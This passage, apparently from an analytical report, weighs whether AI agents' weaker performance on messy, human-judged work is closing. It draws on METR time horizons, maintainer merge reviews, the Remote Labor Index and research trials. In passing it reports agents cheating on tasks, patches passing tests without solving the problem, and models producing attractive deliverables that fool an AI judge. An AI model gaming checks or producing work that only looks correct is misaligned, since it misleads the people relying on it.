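The 30% figure was out of date when his article appeared in January 2026. It fits the first version of the paper, whose comparison by messiness included no models released after 2024. It almost certainly doesn't hold for o3, which averaged about 63% across HCAST and RE-Bench. If o3 had scored only 30% on the messier half, it would have needed about 97% on the cleaner half, even though that half also includes long tasks. The low score is also partly due to length, because the messier tasks take people longer.

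Even a correct figure of 30% would not show how fast the score was rising. On the illustrative curve, an agent at 30% needs 1.4 more doublings to reach 50%. This would take about 10 months if its horizon on messy tasks doubled every 7 months, and about 20 months if it doubled every 14. A score of 30% is therefore compatible with both the same-rate and the separate-bottleneck readings. Comparisons between kinds of work also show that growth rate can't be inferred from level. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were much shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate, while the horizon for self-driving grew more slowly.

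In the comments on Witkin's article in Transformer, one reader argued that the exact values on METR's graph hardly matter if the growth is exponential. Witkin answered that the errors in METR's data vary in size, so they can distort the trend as well as the level. For example, people working outside their speciality might take far too long on long tasks but only slightly too long on short ones. Correcting the times would then make the task lengths more similar and the horizon's growth slower.

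METR has seen errors of this kind change a trend. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues, comes with estimates of how long each fix should take. The estimates for the easiest group averaged about 4 minutes, but when Kwa and colleagues timed people on four of those issues, the fixes took about 33 minutes. This made the horizons of weaker models much too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than 6 minutes on METR's own tasks, whereas o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. As a result, the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified appeared to double in less than three months. In its January note, METR argues that its main trend is much less sensitive to such errors because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. The messier and cleaner halves cover a smaller range because they leave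 out the tiny decisions.

The messiness comparison avoids most of the timing problem in another way, by following success rates on a fixed set of tasks. The human times only determine which tasks count as under an hour. If some of those times are too long, a few tasks are in the wrong panel, but the agents' success rates on those tasks stay the same.

Leaked answers are a more serious problem. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite and found that 11 have public solutions and another 10 consist of public tasks. Newer models have had more chance to see this material in training, and remembering answers raises their scores just as better ability would. If most of the leaked solutions belong to clean tasks, the cleaner half's gain is inflated, and agents improved faster on messy tasks relative to clean ones than the comparison suggests. The bias runs the other way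 if more belong to messy tasks. For instance, a bug taken from a public code repository earns a messiness point because it comes from real life, and its fix may be online. Witkin does not break down the leaks by messiness, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

When a reader at Transformer suggested that the METR graph must contain some information, Witkin replied that it shouldn't change anyone's views beyond showing that AI is getting better at software engineering. He adds that other benchmarks with similar trends don't help, because they share METR's flaws and AI companies train their models to do well on them. Witkin's position gives the comparison by messiness too little weight. If agents had stopped improving on the messier tasks, a graph of their success rates should have shown it, unless leaked solutions account for most of a 40-point gain. Witkin has a much stronger case against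 using the comparison to claim that messier and cleaner tasks improved at the same rate.

### Newer models

In 2026, a researcher used METR's task data to look for features that explain why newer agents do better on some tasks than on others of the same length. The researcher put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and asked it to grade about 25 features, most of them yes or no. Several features, such as whether the agent can easily check its score and whether it can recover from any state it gets into, are roughly the opposite of METR's messiness features. The researcher then compared these grades with how far Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of the success rate expected from each task's length.

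The results were mostly null. The researcher had named three features in advance as the most promising, including whether an agent can improve its score step by step using known methods. Their effects were small, with wide margins of error, and one was the opposite of what was expected. On the longer list of features, the only one with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, and it barely reached significance on one of three measures.

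We would expect this result if METR's penalty had faded as models changed, but it isn't strong evidence that the penalty has faded. The researcher tested features one at a time or in small combinations, while the messiness score sums 16 features, so the tests could have missed effects that are weak individually but visible in the total. GPT-5.4 may also have graded some features badly, and the researcher checked only a limited number of its answers. Agents that cheated on a task scored zero even if they could have solved it honestly, which adds noise.

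The suite may also have become too easy. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even the enlarged suite has relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do. When agents pass nearly every task, there are few failures left to link to any task feature. The researcher still thinks agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and suspects the main reasons are how closely a task resembles the training data and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps. The analysis also covers only four models, released within a few months of each other, so it cannot show whether the penalty has changed over time.

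No one appears to have published a repeat of METR's messiness comparison with models released after May 2025. METR has put the data for both its original and enlarged task suites online, and the enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Repeating the comparison on tasks under an hour would reveal little, because the best agents pass most of them, so the gap between messier and cleaner tasks would have narrowed whether the penalty is shrinking or persistent. The longer tasks would be a better test, although 31 is a small number to split into messier and cleaner groups.

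## Does the gap close when people, not tests, judge the code?

Agents do much worse when a software project's maintainers judge their code than when tests do, and it isn't clear whether that gap is growing. Coding is a good place to check because people and tests can grade the same patch, so only the standard changes. METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks was less direct because the two halves had no tasks in common.

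In these experiments the agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. The maintainers responsible for that code review the request and either merge it or ask for changes. Their review adds two of METR's messiness features, because the scoring is no longer purely automatic and the code has to meet requirements the task doesn't state. Most of the other features don't change; for instance, a bad patch is still easy to discard.

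### A five-minute job that took an outsider 93 minutes

Kwa and colleagues tried GPT-4o, o1 and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five issues from METR's own code, one of which they split in two. These issues were real work for METR's staff, and nobody had filtered out the ones that tests couldn't check. Maintainers scored each solution as they would a colleague's pull request. A patch earned 1 if they could merge it as is, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. Outside contractors also attempted four of the issues.

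| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fix a crash when saving a chart | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.88 |
| 8: reweight runs in a statistical analysis | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-2: half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11: write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

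The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often didn't know the project's tools or had to remind themselves how a statistical method worked.

The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. With its horizon of 39 minutes, o1 should succeed in about 80% of attempts at these four issues if we measure their length by the maintainers' times, and in about 33% if we use the contractors' times. Both predictions use the illustrative curve with a slope of 0.6. Its average score was 0.43, which is closer to the second prediction. This makes sense because the people METR uses to time the tasks in its suite also lack inside knowledge, like the contractors.

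Part of an apparent messiness penalty can come from timing people who already know the code. If an evaluator timed contractors on clean test problems and maintainers on real work, the horizon on real work would be 5 to 18 times shorter even if messiness made no difference to agents. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling. An employer who already has a maintainer still faces this disadvantage, because the agent has to compete with someone who can do the work in five minutes. But the disadvantage is a constant factor unless knowing the code matters more or less as tasks get longer. Four issues are too few to tell whether it does. The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time was lowest on the longest issue, but the contractor's solution there still needed changes.

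The contractors' times don't fully explain the models' failures, though. Issue 11 only asked for simple comments in ten Python files, yet no model completed it in 30 runs, although one GPT-4o attempt seems to have needed only minor changes. o1 should complete a task that takes a contractor 93 minutes about a third of the time. Kwa and colleagues observe that models already know the tools that slow contractors down, but struggle with the larger context of a real codebase.

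The experiment also mixes two possible causes, because the agents faced unfamiliar code and human graders at the same time.

### Correct code that still needs work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) grades the same patches both with tests and by human review. METR took 18 issues from large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests the developers had written for their fixes.

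The agent passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about 50 minutes, so the illustrative curve predicts roughly 40% success on tasks that take 1.3 hours. If the right times to use were those of contractors, and they needed five times as long as the developers, the curve would predict about 14%. The insiders' times therefore predicted the agent's success quite well under automatic scoring. One reason may be that these projects discuss everything in public and document their code heavily, so the agent could read much of what an insider knows. Some of the models' trouble with METR's internal issues may also have come from the human graders rather than from unfamiliar code.

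METR's researchers then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses such as hard-to-read code. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

For one of the issues, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Its version passed all 26 of the developers' test cases. But it repeated unnecessary checks and didn't use a library function that already did part of the job, and the agent's own tests and documentation weren't good enough. The reviewers thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

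Finishing the four test-passing patches would take an estimated 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. An agent that leaves a third of the work undone is still useful, but a yes-or-no decision on merging doesn't show this.

Four patches are too few to estimate a merge rate. Even if maintainers would accept half of all test-passing patches, they would reject four in a row 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The comparison covers a single model, so it can't show a trend. Patches that failed the tests had formatting problems about as often as patches that passed (73% against 75%), and the rates of documentation problems were also close. This may mean that writing correct code and writing code that fits a project are largely separate abilities, in which case they needn't improve at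 the same pace. METR thought they might still improve together, because the agent was already making partial progress on the softer requirements.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

Seven months later, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison with more models and with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real programming issues discussed earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, had already run five models on it, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from September 2025. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed the models' patches for 95 issues without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Apart from a small side check, they saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted patches that failed as rejected.

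The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the agents' merge rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have got into the projects. METR also converted both results into time horizons:

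| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 issues) | Horizon by tests | Horizon by merge decisions | Horizon factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

These horizons are based on SWE-bench's own time estimates, so they aren't comparable with the ones from METR's suite. They are also uncertain, because most of the issues take a similar amount of time and the curves extrapolate beyond the data. The factors in the last column vary too much to show a trend. But every model's horizon is shorter when maintainers rather than tests judge the code, usually by a lot.

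The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely changed, although many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. Agents can therefore improve for a while with little change in the merge rate.

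### Is the merge rate rising more slowly?

METR found that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% range runs from about 1 point faster to 20 points slower. METR calls this weak evidence, and the result depends on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In two of the projects, Sphinx and pytest, merge rates rose more than 20 points a year more slowly than test scores, but in the third, scikit-learn, they rose 12 points faster. Under a more lenient standard, which counts a patch if the maintainer thinks it is more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the rate again rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score.

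The difference is smaller in log-odds. METR doesn't report this comparison, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. The test score rose by about 28 points a year, and the adjusted merge rate by about 18.5. Over the 15 months between the oldest and newest models, the fitted lines rise from 33% to 69% on tests and from about 17% to 40% on merge decisions. The odds of passing the tests grew about 4.5-fold, and the odds of a merge about 3.4-fold. In log-odds, the yearly gain is 1.2 on tests and 0.9 to 1.0 on merges. The lower merge figure uses the unadjusted rates.

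So the merge rate grew about two-thirds as fast as the test score in percentage points, but about four-fifths as fast in log-odds. With only 95 issues per model, sampling error alone puts a margin of about 0.6 log-odds either way on the yearly gain for merges, well above the remaining difference of 0.2 or 0.3. The data therefore don't establish that the merge rate grew more slowly, though that remains the best single guess. If that guess were right, and each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds, the horizon factor would grow by 25–40% a year. That would be a real but moderate bottleneck, but five models are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

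METR's comparison of doubling times doesn't settle whether the gap is closing. METR estimated that the horizon took 9.8 months longer to double under maintainer review than under tests, but the 95% interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer. METR says an interval that wide is hard to take seriously.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* makes a much stronger claim, that merge rates did not rise between early 2025 and the end of METR's data. The blog predicted each model's merge rate from the other four models' rates. A flat line gave the smallest squared error (0.0100), compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a steady rise. If merge rates did stop rising while test scores climbed, this would be a plateau, the extreme form of the separate-bottleneck reading.

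Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. When the test leaves out the only model from 2024, it fits a line to four models released within about seven months of each other and extends it back another eight months. A rising line can easily predict the omitted model less accurately than a flat one, even when the rise is real. The flat line's result does show that METR's data provides little evidence about the trend, which is also a problem for anyone using it to show steady improvement.

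Joel Becker, one of the researchers on the study, is more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he thinks that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. By the delay formula, such gaps would close in 3 to 20 months. But this assumes the same-rate reading, which his own study couldn't establish.

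### One attempt, strict reviewers and old models

The agents in METR's study had a single attempt, while a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR says the results therefore don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting might fix many of the complaints about style and project standards. This is a good reason to question the measured size of the gap, but it affects the trend only if newer agents have also become better at using feedback. In that case, the single-attempt results would understate their progress.

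However, revision requires someone to spend time writing comments. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who followed more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, the share of merge requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and the average time from submission to merging rose by 49%. Agents filed only about 11% of the requests, so much of the extra revision and delay probably involves code that people wrote with AI help. The total effort is hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

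Reviewers also disagree with each other and with their own projects' past decisions. Simon Ritter, an executive at software company Azul, argues in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that good code style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. Style can't be the whole explanation, since maintainers also rejected patches that didn't solve the problem. On METR's internal issues, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors, so people who know the code can grade it fairly consistently. A yes-or-no merge decision is noisier than a score. Maintainers rated about 85% of the old human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, yet accepted only 68%.

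Dividing by 68% corrects for this if maintainers are as strict with agents' patches as with good human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so it could be off by about 13 points either way. With a baseline of 55%, the adjusted merge rate would have risen by 23 points a year, and with 81%, by about 16. Both are slower than the 28 points a year on tests, so noise in the baseline affects the size of the slowdown in percentage points but doesn't remove it.

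OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests may also reject valid solutions, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change. METR's method would count those valid patches as rejected by the maintainers. In METR's side check, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

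The age of the models is a bigger problem. The newest one in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Are LLMs not getting better?* says that most people noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came later. Such impressions are weak evidence, but METR's data can't be used to test them because it doesn't include those models.

One newer result comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers from 36 projects wrote its criteria for what they would merge. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the best model on the hardest subset, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. So a 2026 model still fails at some coding work when maintainers set the standard. The score doesn't show that merge rates have stalled, because the subset is deliberately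 hard and no older model's score on it is available.

Repeating METR's study on the same 95 issues with 2026 models would be more informative. The measure to track would be the merge rate itself rather than the gap between it and the test score.

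## Are agents improving on work that calls for judgment?

Agents are improving quickly at freelance projects that people grade. They are still weak at work that depends more on judgment, such as choosing a research direction, and there is little evidence of how fast they are improving at it.

A maintainer reviewing a patch can run the program and compare the new code with the rest of the project. Judgment matters more in deciding what is worth doing or when a result is good enough, which no test can settle.

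### A horizon of about a working week

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's estimates of the abilities that would help publicly available models speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original suite, and others that are more open-ended than the originals.

Press accounts of the update report that the best current horizon is about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that amounts to tenfold growth in a year. That doubling time is about a sixth shorter than METR's January estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. Progress may have sped up, but the new tasks could also explain the change, since expanding the task suite last time also shortened the estimate.

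The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth. The wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in February already included a 40-hour week, which is beyond the range of the previous suite. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the new doubling time is stable to within 10%, as the earlier one was, it is between about 3.2 and 4 months. Under the same-rate reading, agents would have to improve at this pace on messy work too.

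### Two tasks that no program can score

METR also gave models two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, the models designed new tests of what AI can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Like a yes-or-no merge decision, that result doesn't tell us how close the designs came to being useful.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be clearer evidence of a messiness penalty, because reading and scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week. Designing a good evaluation could take a researcher several weeks, and an agent with a one-week horizon would often fail at even a clean task of that length.

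These results show how well models do now but don't measure how fast they are improving. To measure that, METR would need to give older and newer models the same design brief and the same arguments, then compare the improvement with that on clean tasks over the same period.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-led a separate test of agents on open-ended research, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

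### Why scores near zero hide the trend

If nearly every agent fails a test, its scores can't show whether agents are improving quickly or slowly. This problem, called a floor effect, appeared in the early RE-Bench scores.

Suppose a researcher needs a month, or about 167 hours, to design a useful evaluation, and messiness makes agents' horizons 8 times shorter on this kind of work. On the illustrative curve from earlier, an agent with a 40-hour horizon on clean tasks would produce a useful design about 5% of the time. If reviewers looked at 20 of its designs, there would be about a 40% chance that none were useful.

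The table shows two projections that assume the clean horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The messy horizon doubles at the same rate in one projection and every 7.2 months in the other.

| Months later | Useful designs, same rate | Useful designs, half the rate | Expected number in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 1 and 1 |
| 3.6 | 8% | 6% | 2 and 1 |
| 7.2 | 14% | 8% | 3 and 2 |
| 14.4 | 35% | 14% | 7 and 3 |
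| 21.6 | 64% | 22% | 13 and 4 |

For the first seven months, chance could easily hide the difference. After 14 months the two cases differ enough for 20 designs to give a useful hint, although a larger sample would be better. So we might see METR's result under the same-rate reading, even though "none useful" sounds like evidence for a separate bottleneck. The result would also be unsurprising if agents had made no progress on this work at all.

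Partial scores help with this problem. If METR's researchers gave designs from older models 2 out of 10 and designs from newer ones 5, they would have evidence of progress even if none of the designs were useful yet. A model's scores on the philosophical arguments can also show progress by moving gradually closer to people's.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance jobs, with human-graded results since October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours per project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent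 of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

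One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, plus realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The brief specifies what to make, but someone still has to judge whether the ring looks professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls the version by Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, much better than earlier attempts. The ring still wouldn't satisfy a client, partly because the agent put little effort into the prongs that hold the stone.

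When the benchmark came out, its creators described performance in *Remote Labor Index* as "near the floor". UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, gives 2.5% for the leading agent, Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Those scores are equivalent to six, five and four projects out of 240, so the ranking meant almost nothing. The best score has since risen a long way:

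| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | 6 | Earlier |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 | Earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | New, $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | New, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | New, $150 per project |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the top score to July 2026. Both it and The Decoder give the figure as 16.1%, but the difference is less than one project. Sampling error can't explain the rise, since with 240 projects the 95% range is roughly 1–5% for the launch score and 12–21% for Fable 5.

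The odds of matching the professional grew about sevenfold in around eight months, a gain of 2.0 in log-odds. If the clean horizon doubles every 3.6 to 4 months, the illustrative curve predicts a gain of 1.2 or 1.3 over the same period, which would have taken the best score from 2.5% to 8% or 9%. The comparison is rough because the curve's slope comes from software tasks, but it gives no sign that human-graded work is lagging behind.

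Some of the gain came from the new setup. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds (the software through which a model acts). Agents could operate more than 30 professional applications on a full desktop and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The center says this improved the results. Fable 5's larger budget mostly reflects its higher price, so it didn't necessarily allow three times as much work.

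If the new setup alone would have doubled the launch agents' score to 5%, the models' own gain would be about 1.3 in log-odds, in line with the trend on clean tasks. If it would have tripled their score, the gain would be only 0.8, and progress would look slower than on clean tasks. Rerunning an older model in the new setup would show which estimate is closer.

Forecasters also can't calculate a horizon factor from this series. The center found that agents' success on these projects doesn't fall as the human time rises, and may rise slightly. Agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. A time horizon has no clear meaning when longer work isn't harder for agents, so forecasters have to follow the success rate instead.

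The projects also don't test some kinds of judgment, such as deciding what to commission, which the client has already done. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that agents could take over whole professions. Many projects also require an agent to see well and operate graphical software, which current models are weak at. An agent that learned to use a 3D-modelling program properly could score much higher without getting better at deciding what is worth making.

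### An AI judge that new models can fool

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables in the appropriate software and judged whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center tuned this judge on four earlier agents, which human evaluators had given a combined success rate of 3.3%, and then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
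|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Between the earlier agents and Opus 4.8, the odds of success grew 2.7-fold by the human grades but about sevenfold by the AI judge's. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it can help show which model is better, but it greatly exaggerated the size of the improvement.

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive, AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the model and look at its geometry, and AI judges are poor at operating 3D modeling software.

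Steep trends on judgment tasks are less trustworthy when an AI does the grading, because newer models may be improving faster at producing work that looks right than at producing work that is right. If so, an automatic grader will make the messiness penalty appear to shrink faster than it does.

### Research that the original authors rejected

Open-ended research requires more judgment than a freelance brief because the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's papers as they would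 conference submissions.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for computing power, and web access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Originality scored higher, at 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 for the other. The authors mainly complained that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. They also found the writing dense and the results of limited interest compared with earlier work.

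The agents had started well, understanding the questions and proposing directions close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and treated the failures as real findings. A weak test can miss a real effect, so a negative result from one is a poor reason to drop a hypothesis. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and made no major changes to their approach after that. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and hours left, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

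Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, and in dozens of rounds the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the same problems that the human authors later did. So the systems could at least partly recognise weak research, but the agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of designing a better study.

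The critic in the Remote Labor Index setup was more helpful, possibly because another round of work can fix a badly drawn ring, whereas a badly designed study may need to be started over. If so, agents might improve quickly at work they can polish and more slowly at work where they have to abandon a plan.

A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own coding agent, produced similar results and nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a fault in the first agent's scaffold caused them. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues think the poor quality was unmistakable.

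The length of the work may explain some of the failure. If the original research took three months of full-time work, or about 520 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on a clean task of that length only about 10% of the time on the illustrative curve. Given two such tasks, it would fail both about 80% of the time, so the two rejections alone are weak evidence of a messiness penalty. The way the agents failed is better evidence, because they completed the engineering and stopped with time to spare.

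The study can't show whether agents are improving, since it didn't grade any older models. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Comparing the study's results with earlier successes like this one would wrongly suggest that agents got worse at research over the following year. The questions and reviewers were different, and conference review is erratic. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

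Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. One of the two original papers is now public, so a later model might find the answer online or have seen it in training. A fairer way to measure progress would be to give each new unpublished question to an older and a newer model at the same time, then have the same authors grade both answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

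### Small gains on an open-ended research problem

METR has compared older and newer models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a research problem that is open-ended but easy to score. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. They have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 per run looking for further improvements.

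The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. By that estimate, the human labour to match GPT-5.5's gain would cost about $2,500, and to match Claude Opus 4.8's about $3,750.

The newer models were clearly better, but we can't say by what factor, because the older ones scored zero. This also isn't a pure test of judgment, since a timer shows whether an idea worked. But choosing which ideas to try still matters a great deal, and the human contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

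## What do records of agents' work inside AI companies show?

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often agents complete tasks from the companies' own staff. Nobody wrote these tasks to be easy to score, so they are closer to ordinary messy work than benchmark tasks are. OpenAI's figures for March to October 2026 don't settle whether the penalty is shrinking or persistent. On tasks of several hours, success rose about as fast as the trend on clean tasks would predict. But Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, also from OpenAI's data, that the length of tasks that agents complete reliably has grown far more slowly, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

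### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI published two reports on its agents' work. The first, released in September, covers January to July. The company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of other agents' work, to determine whether tasks had succeeded. It then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The tasks came from people throughout the research organisation, including those who manage projects or build infrastructure.

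Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the messiest work. If a researcher asks for a plan and then changes direction, there may be no clear result, while a crashed program leaves plenty of evidence. The success rates therefore cover work that is messier than METR's tasks but less messy than the researchers' requests as a whole.

The September report counts tasks as successes even if a human helped. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The November report counts tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes that OpenAI also updated its method. A forecaster who combined the two series could mistake the change in definition for a change in the agents' performance.

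### From March to October

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the source of the March to October figures given earlier, dates the second report to 18 November. OpenAI estimates that success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, so the odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

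If the horizon on clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate has it, the illustrative curve predicts that the odds of success will grow 3.2-fold over seven months. The odds on research work at OpenAI kept up with that pace, at least for tasks of these lengths. The prediction is rough, but if a bottleneck had halved the rate of progress, the odds would have grown only 1.8-fold.

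Agents' success rate on longer tasks is still low. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were failing about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true if the agents sometimes complete several days' work but often fail at tasks that would take a person a day or less.

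Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
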